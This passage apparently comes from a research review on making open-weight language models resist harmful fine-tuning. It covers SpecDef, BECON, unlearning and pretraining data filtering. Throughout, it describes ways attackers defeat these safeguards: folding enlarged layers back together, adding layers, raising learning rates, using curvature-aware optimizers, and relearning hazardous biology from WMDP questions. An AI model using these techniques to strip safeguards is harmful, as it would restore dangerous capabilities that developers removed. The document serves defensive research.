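$$W = \underbrace{U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top}_{\text{compensating layer}}\;\underbrace{U\tilde\Sigma V^\top}_{\text{enlarged layer}}$$

In most of the language model experiments, SpecDef enlarged 25 singular values in each of five layers. The developer runs the calculation once before release. It takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion weights.

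An attacker who fine-tunes at a normal learning rate then breaks the model, and at a rate low enough to avoid this, the updates should be too small to have any effect. Many language models learn nothing at learning rates below 0.000001, so the paper suggests starting with an α of about a million, the reciprocal of that rate. Smaller values often worked in the experiments.

### Relearning after earlier defences and after SpecDef

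The main experiment tested whether models with 8 billion weights could relearn hazardous biology. Rosati and colleagues trained each model on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and tested it on 255 others. They stopped training when the model scored over 60 percent, when its perplexity on ordinary text doubled, or after 510 steps. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a doubling means the loss has risen by about 0.69. They counted a doubling as collapse and therefore as a success for the defence.

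The table gives the average number of steps over three runs. Most of the earlier defences in it are unlearning methods, but representation rerouting (RR) instead disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text.

| Defence | Score before attack | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
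| RR | 25.1% | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9% | not in 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | not in 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | not in 510 | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | not in 510 | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | not in 510 | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | not in 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| SpecDef, α = 10,000 | 20.4% | collapsed by 10 | collapsed by 10 | collapsed by 10 | collapsed by 10 |

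At the two higher learning rates, every earlier defence failed within 70 steps. At the lowest rate, even the undefended model needed 93 steps, so almost anything that slowed training a little would look strong, and most of the earlier defences do. The attack used questions in the same format as the test, so it may have been easier than teaching a model the same material from scientific papers. This doesn't affect the comparison between defences, because they all faced the same attack.

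The researchers applied SpecDef to the model that ELM had already stripped of biology knowledge. The model collapsed in every run, with final scores between 17 and 20 percent, worse than guessing. Ordinary performance hardly changed, and even with an α of one billion, no score on four general tests moved by more than one point.

SpecDef was less reliable at protecting refusals. When a Llama model with an α of 10,000 was fine-tuned on BeaverTails, some runs at most learning rates became harmful before the model collapsed. At the lowest rate, this took about 13 steps, compared with 293 for the unmodified model. Every run collapsed only with an α of a million, leaving harmfulness scores between 2 and 4 percent. The pattern was similar for GPT-OSS-20B under LoRA fine-tuning. An α of 10,000 caused collapse in every run, but with an α of 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, at least one run became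 harmful, and the attack took about 16 steps instead of 580.

A weak version of SpecDef can therefore be worse than no defence. Sharper curvature comes with larger gradients, which help the attacker if the model doesn't break. This fits the bounds Nguyen and colleagues proved. Weak SpecDef can also weaken another defence. A model protected by RepNoise scored 9.8 percent on harmfulness after 2,597 steps of an attack at the lowest learning rate. With SpecDef added at an α of 1,000, the same attack raised the score to 70.5 percent in about 40 steps, and none of the runs collapsed. But TAR and GradDiff combined well with SpecDef.

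The choice of learning rates may also make SpecDef look more effective than it is. The tests covered the range in which the undefended model learns, down to a rate of 0.000001. But a model with SpecDef is far more sensitive to small changes, so a rate too low to train the original model might still train the defended one.

Their experiments with the image generator Stable Diffusion, which did include lower rates, suggest that this can happen. With an α of 10,000, SpecDef stopped the model from relearning Van Gogh's style at a learning rate of 0.0001. At rates of 0.000001 and below, the defended model's pictures resembled Van Gogh's about as closely as those from a successfully attacked undefended model. An α of a million prevented relearning at every rate tested.

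SpecDef also has a practical drawback that the general tests don't measure. Rosati and colleagues report that quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, immediately destroyed the model's numerical stability. They tried quantization as an attack, but many ordinary users compress models this way to run them on their own computers. A model with SpecDef could pass the stability condition as released and still be useless to these users. SpecDef also fails the trainability condition, because it slows training on all data.

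### Attackers who take curvature into account

The bounds above assume an attacker who uses only gradients. Some training methods also estimate curvature, so that they can take smaller steps in steep directions and larger ones in gentle directions. These methods seem well suited to defeating SpecDef, so Rosati and colleagues tested three of them: Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon.

Muon did best. With an α of 1,000 and the highest of three learning rates, it restored the biology score in about 140 steps, fewer than the 316 it needed without SpecDef. With an α of 100,000, all its runs collapsed. Sophia's runs collapsed even at 1,000. The researchers also trained a tiny network to separate points on two intertwined spirals, where guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. With SpecDef, accuracy fell from 83.5 to 61.6 percent for KFAC, a curvature-aware method, and from 79.5 to 64.8 percent for AdaHessian.

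SpecDef resists these methods partly because it puts most of the sharp curvature in the interactions between layers. Practical methods ignore many of these interactions because storing the whole Hessian would take too much memory. Even Newton's method, which uses the whole Hessian, has trouble if the curvature changes quickly from one point to the next. The constant L₂ is an upper bound on the rate of this change. When L₂ is large, Newton's method is guaranteed to make fast progress only very close to the solution. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is weaker here, because enlarging singular values allows L₂ to rise but doesn't guarantee that it will.

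Curvature-aware methods worked much better against several earlier defences. At a learning rate of 0.000001, ordinary training had not undone RepNoise after 510 steps, but AdaHessian undid it in about 65. This suggests that RepNoise doesn't work by sharpening curvature. The singular values of the earlier defences' weight matrices support this, since they look almost the same as the unprotected model's.

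Rosati and colleagues think these defences instead create flat areas, where the gradient on harmful data is so small that training makes little progress. To test this, they slightly sharpened the curvature of the defended models without changing their answers. At a learning rate where 510 steps of training had previously failed, the model protected by RepNoise relearned biology in about 26 steps, and the one protected by RMU in about 23. TAR was more resistant, with an average score of 51 percent and at least one collapsed run. These results explain why several defences looked strong at low learning rates, but they don't show that every defence based on flat areas must fail.

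### What it costs to undo the defence

Two theorems limit what SpecDef and similar methods can achieve. The first shows that a defence that keeps a model's answers the same can raise its sharpest curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. The other influences on curvature are bounded, because training data has a maximum size and the standard activation functions between layers neither amplify their input much nor have steep derivatives.

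The second theorem gives the cost of reversing such a change. Let M be the largest singular value in any of the model's n weight matrices. An attacker can reduce it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

by adding at most (k − 1)n layers, which makes the model about k times larger. The enlarged model gives the same answers. If M is 1,000,000 and k is 3, the largest singular value drops to 100, because 100 × 100 × 100 is a million. The attacker has to train a model with roughly three times as many weights, but can use much larger steps.

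This favours the attacker as M grows. Suppose training works normally once every singular value is 100 or less. The attacker then needs k = 3 when M is a million and k = 6 when M is a trillion, so making M a million times larger only doubles the size of the attacker's model.

Rosati and colleagues tested the theorem on the Llama model after ELM, with SpecDef applied to one layer. With an α of 100,000, the model collapsed under attack, but after they added one layer, it relearned biology in 130 steps. With an α of 1 million, it needed two added layers and 100 steps, and with an α of 1 billion, it needed three added layers and 30 steps. Without SpecDef, the same attack took 80 steps.

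Undoing SpecDef took more resources when it covered the whole model. The test used SmolLM2, a small language model with 360 million weights whose safeguards normally disappear within ten steps of fine-tuning. SpecDef's extra layers increased its size to 876 million weights. To restore normal training, the attacker had to make the defended model about 4 times larger for an α of 100,000, 6 times for 1 million and 10 times for 10 million.

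These multiples rise faster than the simple calculation predicts. If the attacker could tolerate the same singular value in each case, they would be 4, 4.8 and 5.6. Rosati and colleagues explain that even moderate singular values multiply from layer to layer, so the attacker has to reduce them further when SpecDef covers every layer. Three measurements on one small model aren't enough to show how the multiples would grow for a large one.

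Each training step also rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds with the larger model. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the number of weights reached 4.99 billion. The paper gives these figures alongside the tenfold case, but the memory use and number of weights are both about 5.7 times the defended model's original figures, which fits the sixfold case better. In either case the attack remains cheap, since 100 steps at 7.5 seconds each take twelve and a half minutes and cost about 42 cents at 2 dollars an hour.

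Memory could be a more serious obstacle for a larger model. Just holding a model with a trillion weights in memory takes 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Making the model six times larger would raise that number to 150, which would stop many individuals but not a well-funded group.

An attacker who recognizes SpecDef can avoid even this overhead. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker can combine each enlarged layer with the layer that compensates for it, which restores the original matrix without making the model larger. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* similarly describes defences of this kind as trivial to break, because unusually large weights in some layers reveal the change. The measured overhead therefore greatly overstates what an informed attacker would need to break SpecDef, and is more relevant to a hypothetical defence that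 hides its changes better.

### What the theorems rule out

The theorems rule out a security guarantee based only on sharpening a model's curvature while preserving its answers. A defender can make the attack require more compute, but an attacker who knows what the defender did and has enough compute for the larger model can restore fast training. The proof covers networks that pass data through a series of layers. Rosati and colleagues extend it to common modern designs under further conditions, and expect any exceptions to be very unusual architectures.

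Rosati and colleagues also claim more broadly that the same attack works against any method designed to maximize the time harmful training takes. The theorems alone don't establish this. The first theorem applies only to defences that can raise curvature without limit, but a developer might be satisfied with a fixed increase in the attacker's training time. The case against slowing training with bad local minima or greater distance also rests on earlier research and experiments, not on a proof that these approaches can't work. In an appendix, they say that their framework doesn't rule out the earlier defences as a class, because those defences don't work by raising curvature. The evidence against TAR and RepNoise comes from the relearning tests.

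BECON, which Nguyen and colleagues published nine months later, is harder to judge. It also relies on a flat area around the released weights, so the theorems address only part of how it works. Rosati and colleagues found that the flat areas in earlier defences were fragile when they sharpened the curvature. BECON's flat area may be fragile too, but those experiments didn't include it.

Another possibility is to make fast training depend on a secret. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) proposes training a model from the start with a private mask that selects which weights are trained. Fine-tuning without the mask also changes weights that the original training never adapted, which can destabilize the model and cancel out much of the improvement. The paper's theory shows why such fine-tuning often achieves little, but doesn't establish a minimum effort for an attacker.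 The defence also depends on the mask being hard to work out from the published weights, and on nobody leaking it.

Rosati and colleagues recommend that future work on security look beyond the convergence rate, for example to special hardware or encryption. They think SpecDef is more useful for preventing people from accidentally removing safeguards, although those users would probably end up with a broken model.

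## Can a defence block harmful training and still allow harmless training?

SpecDef slows all training, which removes a main reason many people download a model's weights. Fine-tuning lets a hospital teach a model its own record format, or a small language community teach it their language. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) credits fine-tuning with a key role in the widespread adoption of language models. A defence with trainability would preserve these harmless uses.

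### Why the two kinds of training are hard to separate

A defence can tell harmful training from harmless training only by the training examples, which can be very similar. For instance, a model that helps biology students and one that helps a weapons developer both need to know the vocabulary of virology, how viruses infect cells, and something about laboratory work. Most sentences in a dangerous dataset could appear in an ordinary textbook. A defence that makes this shared material hard to learn also blocks the students, but one that leaves it easy to learn lets the attacker teach the model most of what it needs.

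Ponkshe and colleagues looked for directions in a model's weights that affect only safety. A defender who found some could protect them and leave the rest free for ordinary training. The researchers fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 unsafe BeaverTails answers, then compared how the weights had moved. In the ordinary safety-trained models, the main directions of the maths update overlapped most with those of the harmful update. The harmful update overlapped less with the original safety training update, even though harmful fine-tuning undoes safety training.

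They also trained on a mixture of 80 percent maths and 20 percent harmful answers, then tried to remove the harmful part of the resulting update. In a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, this training raised maths accuracy from 61 to 73 percent and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. Removing half of the update's directions lowered harmfulness to 1.69 and accuracy to 65 percent, reversing a similar share of each increase.

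Maths problems and harmful questions overlap despite having little in common as subjects, so two kinds of biology would probably overlap even more. But Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear directions. A defence might still separate the two kinds of data by using more complicated differences between them.

### Slowing only the harmful task

Zheng and colleagues try to separate harmful and harmless tasks using the condition number κ, the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its gentlest. They consider an attacker who trains only a linear layer on top of fixed features.

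Suppose the model has two features. On the harmless task, the loss has a curvature of 100 along the first feature and 1 along the second. On the harmful task, the curvature is 1 along the first and 100 along the second. Both tasks start with a κ of 100, and each takes about 460 steps, as in the earlier example with two weights.

Now the defender shrinks the first feature to a tenth of its size. Curvature along a feature scales with the square of the feature's size, so it falls to a hundredth of its earlier value.

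| | Curvatures before | Steps before | Curvatures after | κ after | Steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless task | 100 and 1 | 460 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful task | 1 and 100 | 460 | 0.01 and 100 | 10,000 | 46,000 |

In this example, harmless training becomes almost instant and harmful training takes a hundred times longer. The model can still give the same answers as before if its output layer multiplies the first feature by ten. An attacker could also multiply that feature by ten, so the example shows how one change can affect two tasks differently, but not that the change is secure.

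The trick works only because the two tasks vary along different features. If the harmful task also had curvatures of 100 and 1, the defender's change would let the attacker finish in one step too. In general, the curvature of each task in this setting is

$$H(\theta)=\theta^\top K\,\theta, \qquad K=X^\top X$$

where X is the task's data and θ the weights that produce the features. Two tasks with the same K have the same curvature whatever θ the defender chooses. Dangerous and ordinary biology won't have exactly the same K, but the more similar they are, the less room the defender has.

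To find a suitable θ for real data, Zheng and colleagues minimize three terms, shown here without the constants that balance them:

$$\frac{2}{\overline{\sigma_H^2}-\sigma_{H,\min}^2}\;+\;\tfrac12\Big(\sigma_{P,\max}^2-\overline{\sigma_P^2}\Big)\;+\;\mathcal{L}_P$$

The σ values are curvatures, H marks the harmful task, P marks the original task, and a bar means an average. The first term shrinks as the smallest curvature of the harmful task falls further below the average, which raises κ for that task. The second shrinks as the largest curvature of the original task falls towards the average, which lowers κ for that task. The third keeps the model good at its original task. Zheng and colleagues prove that small enough steps on either of the first two terms alone move κ in the intended direction. They acknowledge that this guarantee may not hold when the method combines all three terms.

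They tested the method using harmless tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones. In one test, the model had to remain suitable for predicting a house's plot size but become unsuitable for predicting the house's price. Other tests used handwritten digits, and others used two image models, ResNet18 and ViT, trained to recognize everyday objects. For the image models, the task to block was identifying cars or the country where a photo was taken. The table shows how many times larger or smaller κ became. The first two rows compare the immunized model with training directly on the input data, and the other rows compare it with the original model.

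| Model and task to block | κ, task to block | κ, original task | Accuracy on original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, house prices | × 18.9 | × 0.05 | not reported |
| Linear, digits | × 6.3 | × 0.15 | not reported |
| ResNet18, cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet18, countries | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT, cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

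With the new method, κ rose in every row for the task to be blocked and fell for the task to be protected. An older method that simulates an attacker raised κ about sevenfold for the house-price task, but also raised it 3.5-fold for the protected task. On the digits, the new method succeeded for all 90 pairs of tasks, while the older one succeeded for only one pair.

These results show that selective slowing is possible when the tasks differ enough, but the slowdown is modest. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to κ, so even the best result on an image model would make an attack take only about 21 times as many steps. The experiments also test trainability only on the harmless task the model had already learned, whereas people usually fine-tune a model to teach it something new.

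The method has not worked on language models so far. Nguyen and colleagues adapted it to Llama 2 and fine-tuned the defended model on data that included harmful examples. The model then gave unsafe answers to 28 to 39 percent of harmful questions, slightly more than a model with ordinary safety training did after the same fine-tuning.

Protection based on the condition number may also not last when the attacker trains the whole model, because each step changes the features and therefore the curvature. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* raises this concern and proposes limiting how much several harmful steps together can lower the loss, so that training gets stuck at a poor solution. It reports more resistance than methods based on curvature alone, with accuracy on the original task preserved.

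### Plateau regions

BECON, which Nguyen and colleagues designed for language models, combines a higher condition number with a plateau, a region where the harmful loss is almost flat. During immunization, it takes a trial step of length ρ in the direction that reduces the harmful loss fastest, then measures the improvement. For a small step, the improvement is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_{\text{trial}})\;\approx\;\rho\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\rVert$$

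so keeping it small also keeps the harmful gradient small. The plateau term gives more weight to the harmful examples whose loss changes most. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}}+\lambda_2\min_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2-\lambda_3\max_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2$$

The first term is ordinary refusal training, which keeps the plateau around safe behaviour. The last two terms replace the condition number, which takes too much compute to calculate for a language model. BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes a gradient g_k for each. It uses the squared size of the largest gradient as a proxy for the steepest curvature, and the squared size of the smallest as a proxy for the gentlest. These two terms partly counteract the plateau term, which shrinks all harmful gradients, because the last term makes the largest one larger.

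The combination still did better than its parts in one test. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 800 maths problems and 200 harmful examples. The model with ordinary safety training then gave unsafe answers to 23.9 percent of harmful questions. The curvature terms alone reduced this to 20.1 percent, the plateau term alone to about 10 percent, and both together to 3.7 percent. Maths accuracy rose from 10.9 to 15.4 percent, so the defence didn't hinder training on the harmless examples.

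An attacker with the weights can train only on harmful examples. The next table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from Llama 2 after such attacks, for BECON and three older defences. Like BECON, Booster (2025) limits how much one harmful step can reduce the loss, but it has no curvature terms.

| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
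| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 24.3% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 48.8% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 51.9% | 52.5% |

BECON resists short attacks well but not long ones. RepNoise looks better at 20 passes because of one favourable run, but over three runs it averaged 32.3 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for BECON. Booster's results are so close to BECON's that the curvature terms seem to add little when the attacker uses only harmful data.

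Even without a longer attack, a learning rate ten times higher raises BECON's figure from 1.0 to 47.9 percent over five passes, with no extra computation. Nguyen and colleagues describe BECON as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

Its results on harmless fine-tuning are better. After training on film reviews, the immunized model classified 93.5 percent correctly, compared with 93.9 percent for the original model. It did better than the original on news articles, 88.5 percent against 84.1, and somewhat worse on maths problems, 16.0 percent against 18.2. Before any fine-tuning, immunization lowered scores by about four to five points on tests of school science and common sense, hardly changed them on general knowledge, and raised them on a test of truthfulness.

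These harmless tasks are all very different from the harmful data, so they don't show whether someone could still teach the model a closely related subject. The biology experiment doesn't show this either. Nguyen and colleagues combined BECON with an unlearning method, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the model on 60 examples. After this training, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions reached about 36 percent with BECON and 63 percent without it. But they used unrelated general writing to preserve the model's other abilities, and they did not test whether it could still learn ordinary biology, as a university or a vaccine company would need it to.

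Nguyen and colleagues also warn that protection may weaken if the attacker's harmful data differs substantially from the data used for immunization. BECON withstood one change of this kind. When a tenth of the fine-tuning data came from a different collection of harmful examples, the model gave unsafe answers less than 3 percent of the time, compared with 11 to 16 percent without BECON. This was a mild attack because it used few harmful examples and mixed them with harmless data.

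### Harmless training can wear away safeguards

A defence that allows harmless training must also still work after that training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. They did the same with two copies they had first given extra refusal training. The table shows how often each model then gave unsafe answers to the HEx-PHI questions.

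| Llama 3.1 version | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| About 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Training on 100 examples took only 25 steps. Extra refusals made the model safer at first but did little to make that safety last, and the copy with 256 extra refusals lost more safety than the original. Even when Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the models still gave unsafe answers more than half the time.

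In this experiment, full fine-tuning lowered the released model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.6 to 55.0 percent. A careful user might have noticed this and started again with a lower learning rate. The result for LoRA with 5,000 examples is more worrying in practice. The score fell by only about three points, so the model would have seemed to work well, yet it answered nearly half of the harmful questions.

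Other studies disagree about how much ordinary data weakens safeguards. Earlier research summarized in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that training on grade-school maths problems weakened those of a Llama 2 chat model. But when Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 1,000 such problems with LoRA and a low learning rate, it gave unsafe answers only 2 percent of the time without a special defence. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found comparatively modest damage from ordinary data. The training method and learning rate probably explain part of the difference.

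The choice of harmless data also matters. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) selected harmless recordings that were close to harmful content. Training audio models on them raised the jailbreak success rate from single digits to as much as 87 percent. Wang, Hu and colleagues argue that the effect depends mainly on whether training teaches the model to answer requests it would previously have refused. If the model learns this as a general habit, it also starts to answer harmful requests.

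Harmless training can be hard to define. A poison information service might fine-tune a model that refuses too many legitimate questions about overdoses. Every training example would be harmless, but the training would be meant to reduce refusals. A defence that blocked all such training would prevent the service from fixing the problem, while one that allowed it might also let the training weaken the model's refusals on other subjects.

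Accidental damage is easy to repair. Guo and colleagues restored refusals by fine-tuning on 10 safety examples after the 100-example training and on 50 after the 5,000-example training. In the model with the most refusal training, starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut unsafe answers from 59.6 to 2.1 percent without changing the weights. The model can apparently still detect harmful requests but no longer refuses them. A responsible user can therefore fix the problem with little effort if they think to test for it.

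Some defences also seem to help ordinary users more than they hinder attackers. Hossain and colleagues tested CRL, which trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless text apart. After harmless fine-tuning, with settings chosen to bring out the most harm, a Llama 3 model averaged 0.26 on StrongREJECT with CRL and 0.35 without it. After deliberate attacks, it averaged 0.85 with or without CRL. A developer could reasonably use CRL to reduce accidental harm, but should not present it as protection against misuse.

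A defence meant to stop attackers must also survive harmless training. RepNoise lost some of its resistance to harmful fine-tuning after training on one harmless dataset. Nguyen and colleagues tested harmless and harmful data together, but they did not test an attack on a model that someone had already fine-tuned at length for an ordinary purpose. People often publish such models, and an attacker could start from one of them instead of the developer's original.

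### Should a developer release a model that nobody can fine-tune?

A defence that blocks all fine-tuning avoids the problem of overlapping tasks. People could still run the model offline and on private data, give it documents to read, study how it works and keep using the same version for years. This may be enough for someone who only wants a private assistant.

The losses fall mainly on people whose needs the developer did not foresee, such as speakers of languages the model handles badly or laboratories with unusual data. Safety researchers would lose something too, because many of their experiments involve training models. A block on all training would also prevent users from repairing a model, as Guo and colleagues did when they restored refusals by fine-tuning on 10 examples.

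A developer could instead block training on a whole sensitive subject, such as virology, and leave the model trainable on everything else. This is more realistic than blocking only dangerous virology, because film reviews and maths differ from the harmful data much more than harmless virology does. Vaccine researchers would be unable to fine-tune the model for their work, but the developer could offer them a separate model on its own servers, where it can check who they are and what they train on.

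Blocking all training would make most sense for a model so dangerous that the developer would otherwise not release its weights, because the public would gain a model it could use but not fine-tune. But this argument depends on a block that attackers can't remove, and an informed attacker can undo SpecDef without making the model larger. With current methods, the block would mainly stop people who respect the restriction, since those who know how to get around it could still fine-tune the model.

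## Is it better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model?

Most of the defences described so far start with a model that has already learned something dangerous and try to stop people from using fine-tuning to draw out that knowledge. A developer can instead try to build a model that never learned it. The developer then doesn't need to make the model hard to fine-tune, so people can train it for harmless tasks in the usual way. An attacker can fine-tune it just as easily, but has to teach it the missing subject.

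### Changing a habit and teaching a subject

Suppose two models both fail to help with a question about a dangerous virus. One was trained on hundreds of papers on the subject and refuses to answer. The other was trained without those papers, and any answer it gave would be vague or wrong. They look equally safe to an ordinary user, but fine-tuning affects them very differently.

An attacker only has to change one general habit to undo a model's refusals. Refusals about viruses, fraud and explosives are much alike, so every example of compliance moves the weights in roughly the same direction. The examples don't have to contain any virology to undo refusals about viruses. Facts are more independent of one another. A model that learns how one virus enters a cell has learned little about how to grow a different one, so an attacker who wants to restore a whole subject has to teach the model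 many separate facts.

Safeguards that leave the knowledge in place can also fail without fine-tuning, as Kuo, Smith and Yadav found for TAR and SEAM in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026).

### Unlearning, and how relearning tests it

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step so that the model gets worse at predicting dangerous text. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a common baseline, pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards a random vector and holds its activations on other text steady. Both can sharply lower a model's WMDP score, but we can't tell from a low score whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only lost access to it.

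Relearning gives better evidence. A researcher fine-tunes the unlearned model on the subject, counts the tokens it needs to match an ordinary model, and does the same with a model that never studied the subject. The comparison is a simple ratio:

$$r=\frac{n_{\text{unlearned}}}{n_{\text{never taught}}}$$

If r is close to 1, the unlearned model had to learn the subject afresh, and if r is far below 1, it was mostly recovering what it already had. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured both quantities in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using models with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. After RMU, a model needed 13 million tokens of biology to predict biology articles as well as an ordinary model. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed 92 million. That makes r about 0.14 (13/92), so RMU had hidden much more of the model's biology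 knowledge than it had removed.

Suppressed knowledge sometimes comes back after the model is trained on other material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting. They fine-tuned the protected model on general Wikipedia articles, and its knowledge of hazardous biology quickly returned. Those articles could hardly have taught it the subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

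### Deep Ignorance: filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to build a model that had never learned hazardous biology. They filtered its pretraining data, the text a model learns from before any fine-tuning, and trained several versions from scratch.

The filter has two stages. The first uses a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers, which WMDP's creators had chosen as examples of hazardous biology. The researchers removed terms that were also common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 91 percent of the total, went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents checked the rest and removed those it classified as hazardous.

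The keyword list is deliberately cautious. In one test it caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. It includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", so using it alone also keeps some harmless science out of the model.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, the first 500 billion from a main dataset and the last 50 billion from a final dataset richer in scientific text and instructions. The strong filter used only the keyword list and dropped every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main dataset and 9 percent of the final one. The weak filter treated the main dataset the same way but used the classifier on the final one, where it dropped about 5 percent. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models trained on some of the remaining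 text more than once.

Filtering added only 0.83 percent to the computation needed for training, even with both stages applied to all the data. That figure applies to a developer who is about to train a model anyway. To filter the data of an existing model, the developer would have to train it again, and training took about 15,600 processor-hours for each of these fairly small models.

Many WMDP questions are easy to guess, which made the effect harder to measure. Three language models all picked the right answer to 32 percent of the biology questions without seeing the questions, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore added two stricter versions of the test. One leaves out the guessable questions. The other measures the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, without showing it the four options together.

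| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, guessable questions removed | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, each answer scored alone | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the strictest version of the test, the strongly filtered model did no better than chance, and its general ability hardly changed. Before any attack, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering. It did better on multiple choice and slightly worse when the model had to judge each answer alone.

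The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned each model on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, twice updating all weights and twice using LoRA. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, roughly four times the idealized estimate given earlier for an attack of this length. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training defences, and that training on general Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing biology knowledge.

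Filtering did not help when the dangerous information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. The filtered models answered well because they could find the facts they lacked in the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both defences held up best against most attacks. Fine-tuning a model and also giving it the abstracts defeated the defences of every model they tried.

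They argue that this weakness matters less than it seems, because anyone who can find the right document for the model can also read it. That is reasonable for a single abstract, but less reassuring for a very capable model that could read fifty papers, notice where they disagree and explain the result to someone with no training. The 6.9-billion-weight models in these tests were far too weak to show how much that would help.

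### The retest: 126 steps instead of 10,000

In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues included the strongly filtered model in their relearning tests. It scored 41 percent on the WMDP biology questions at the start. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it had reached only 48 percent after 510 steps. But at 0.00003, the highest rate they tested, it passed 60 percent after about 126 steps, which is nearly twice as long as any earlier defence lasted at that rate but far fewer than 10,000 steps.

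The training data probably explains much of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues used scientific papers, most of whose text is irrelevant to the test, while the retest used WMDP questions with their answers. At six questions per step, 126 steps cover about 756 of the 1,020 training questions, so the model passed the mark before it had seen every question once.

Training on questions can teach facts that come up again in other questions. It can also teach a model how WMDP's writers tend to phrase a correct answer. Suppose the strongly filtered model learned to get every guessable question right and did no better on the rest, where O'Brien and colleagues measured 34.7 percent. Its score would be

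$$0.318\times 1+0.682\times 0.347\approx 0.555$$

Better guessing alone could therefore account for about two-thirds of the rise from 41 to 62 percent. The rest may be real learning, or the model may have used clues that the three language models missed.

Two results in *Deep Ignorance* support the idea that scores can rise without the model gaining knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on biology papers rewritten to be false, hoping to make them more resistant, scores on hazardous biology often went up. An attack that adjusted the model's internal activations raised its multiple-choice scores but not its scores when it judged each answer separately. However, training on about 99,000 general multiple-choice questions, with hazardous biology filtered out, raised the stricter multiple-choice score by only two points. Familiarity with the format is therefore not enough to explain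 the retest, though general questions could not teach habits specific to WMDP.

The 60 percent target was also higher than the unfiltered model's score of 52.8 percent, so to reach it the filtered model had to outscore a model trained on the unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues asked instead whether an attack could restore what filtering had removed.

The learning rate may also have contributed. O'Brien and colleagues used 0.00002, between the rate at which the retest failed and the rate at which it succeeded. An attack with papers at a learning rate of 0.00003 would help separate the effect of the rate from that of the data.

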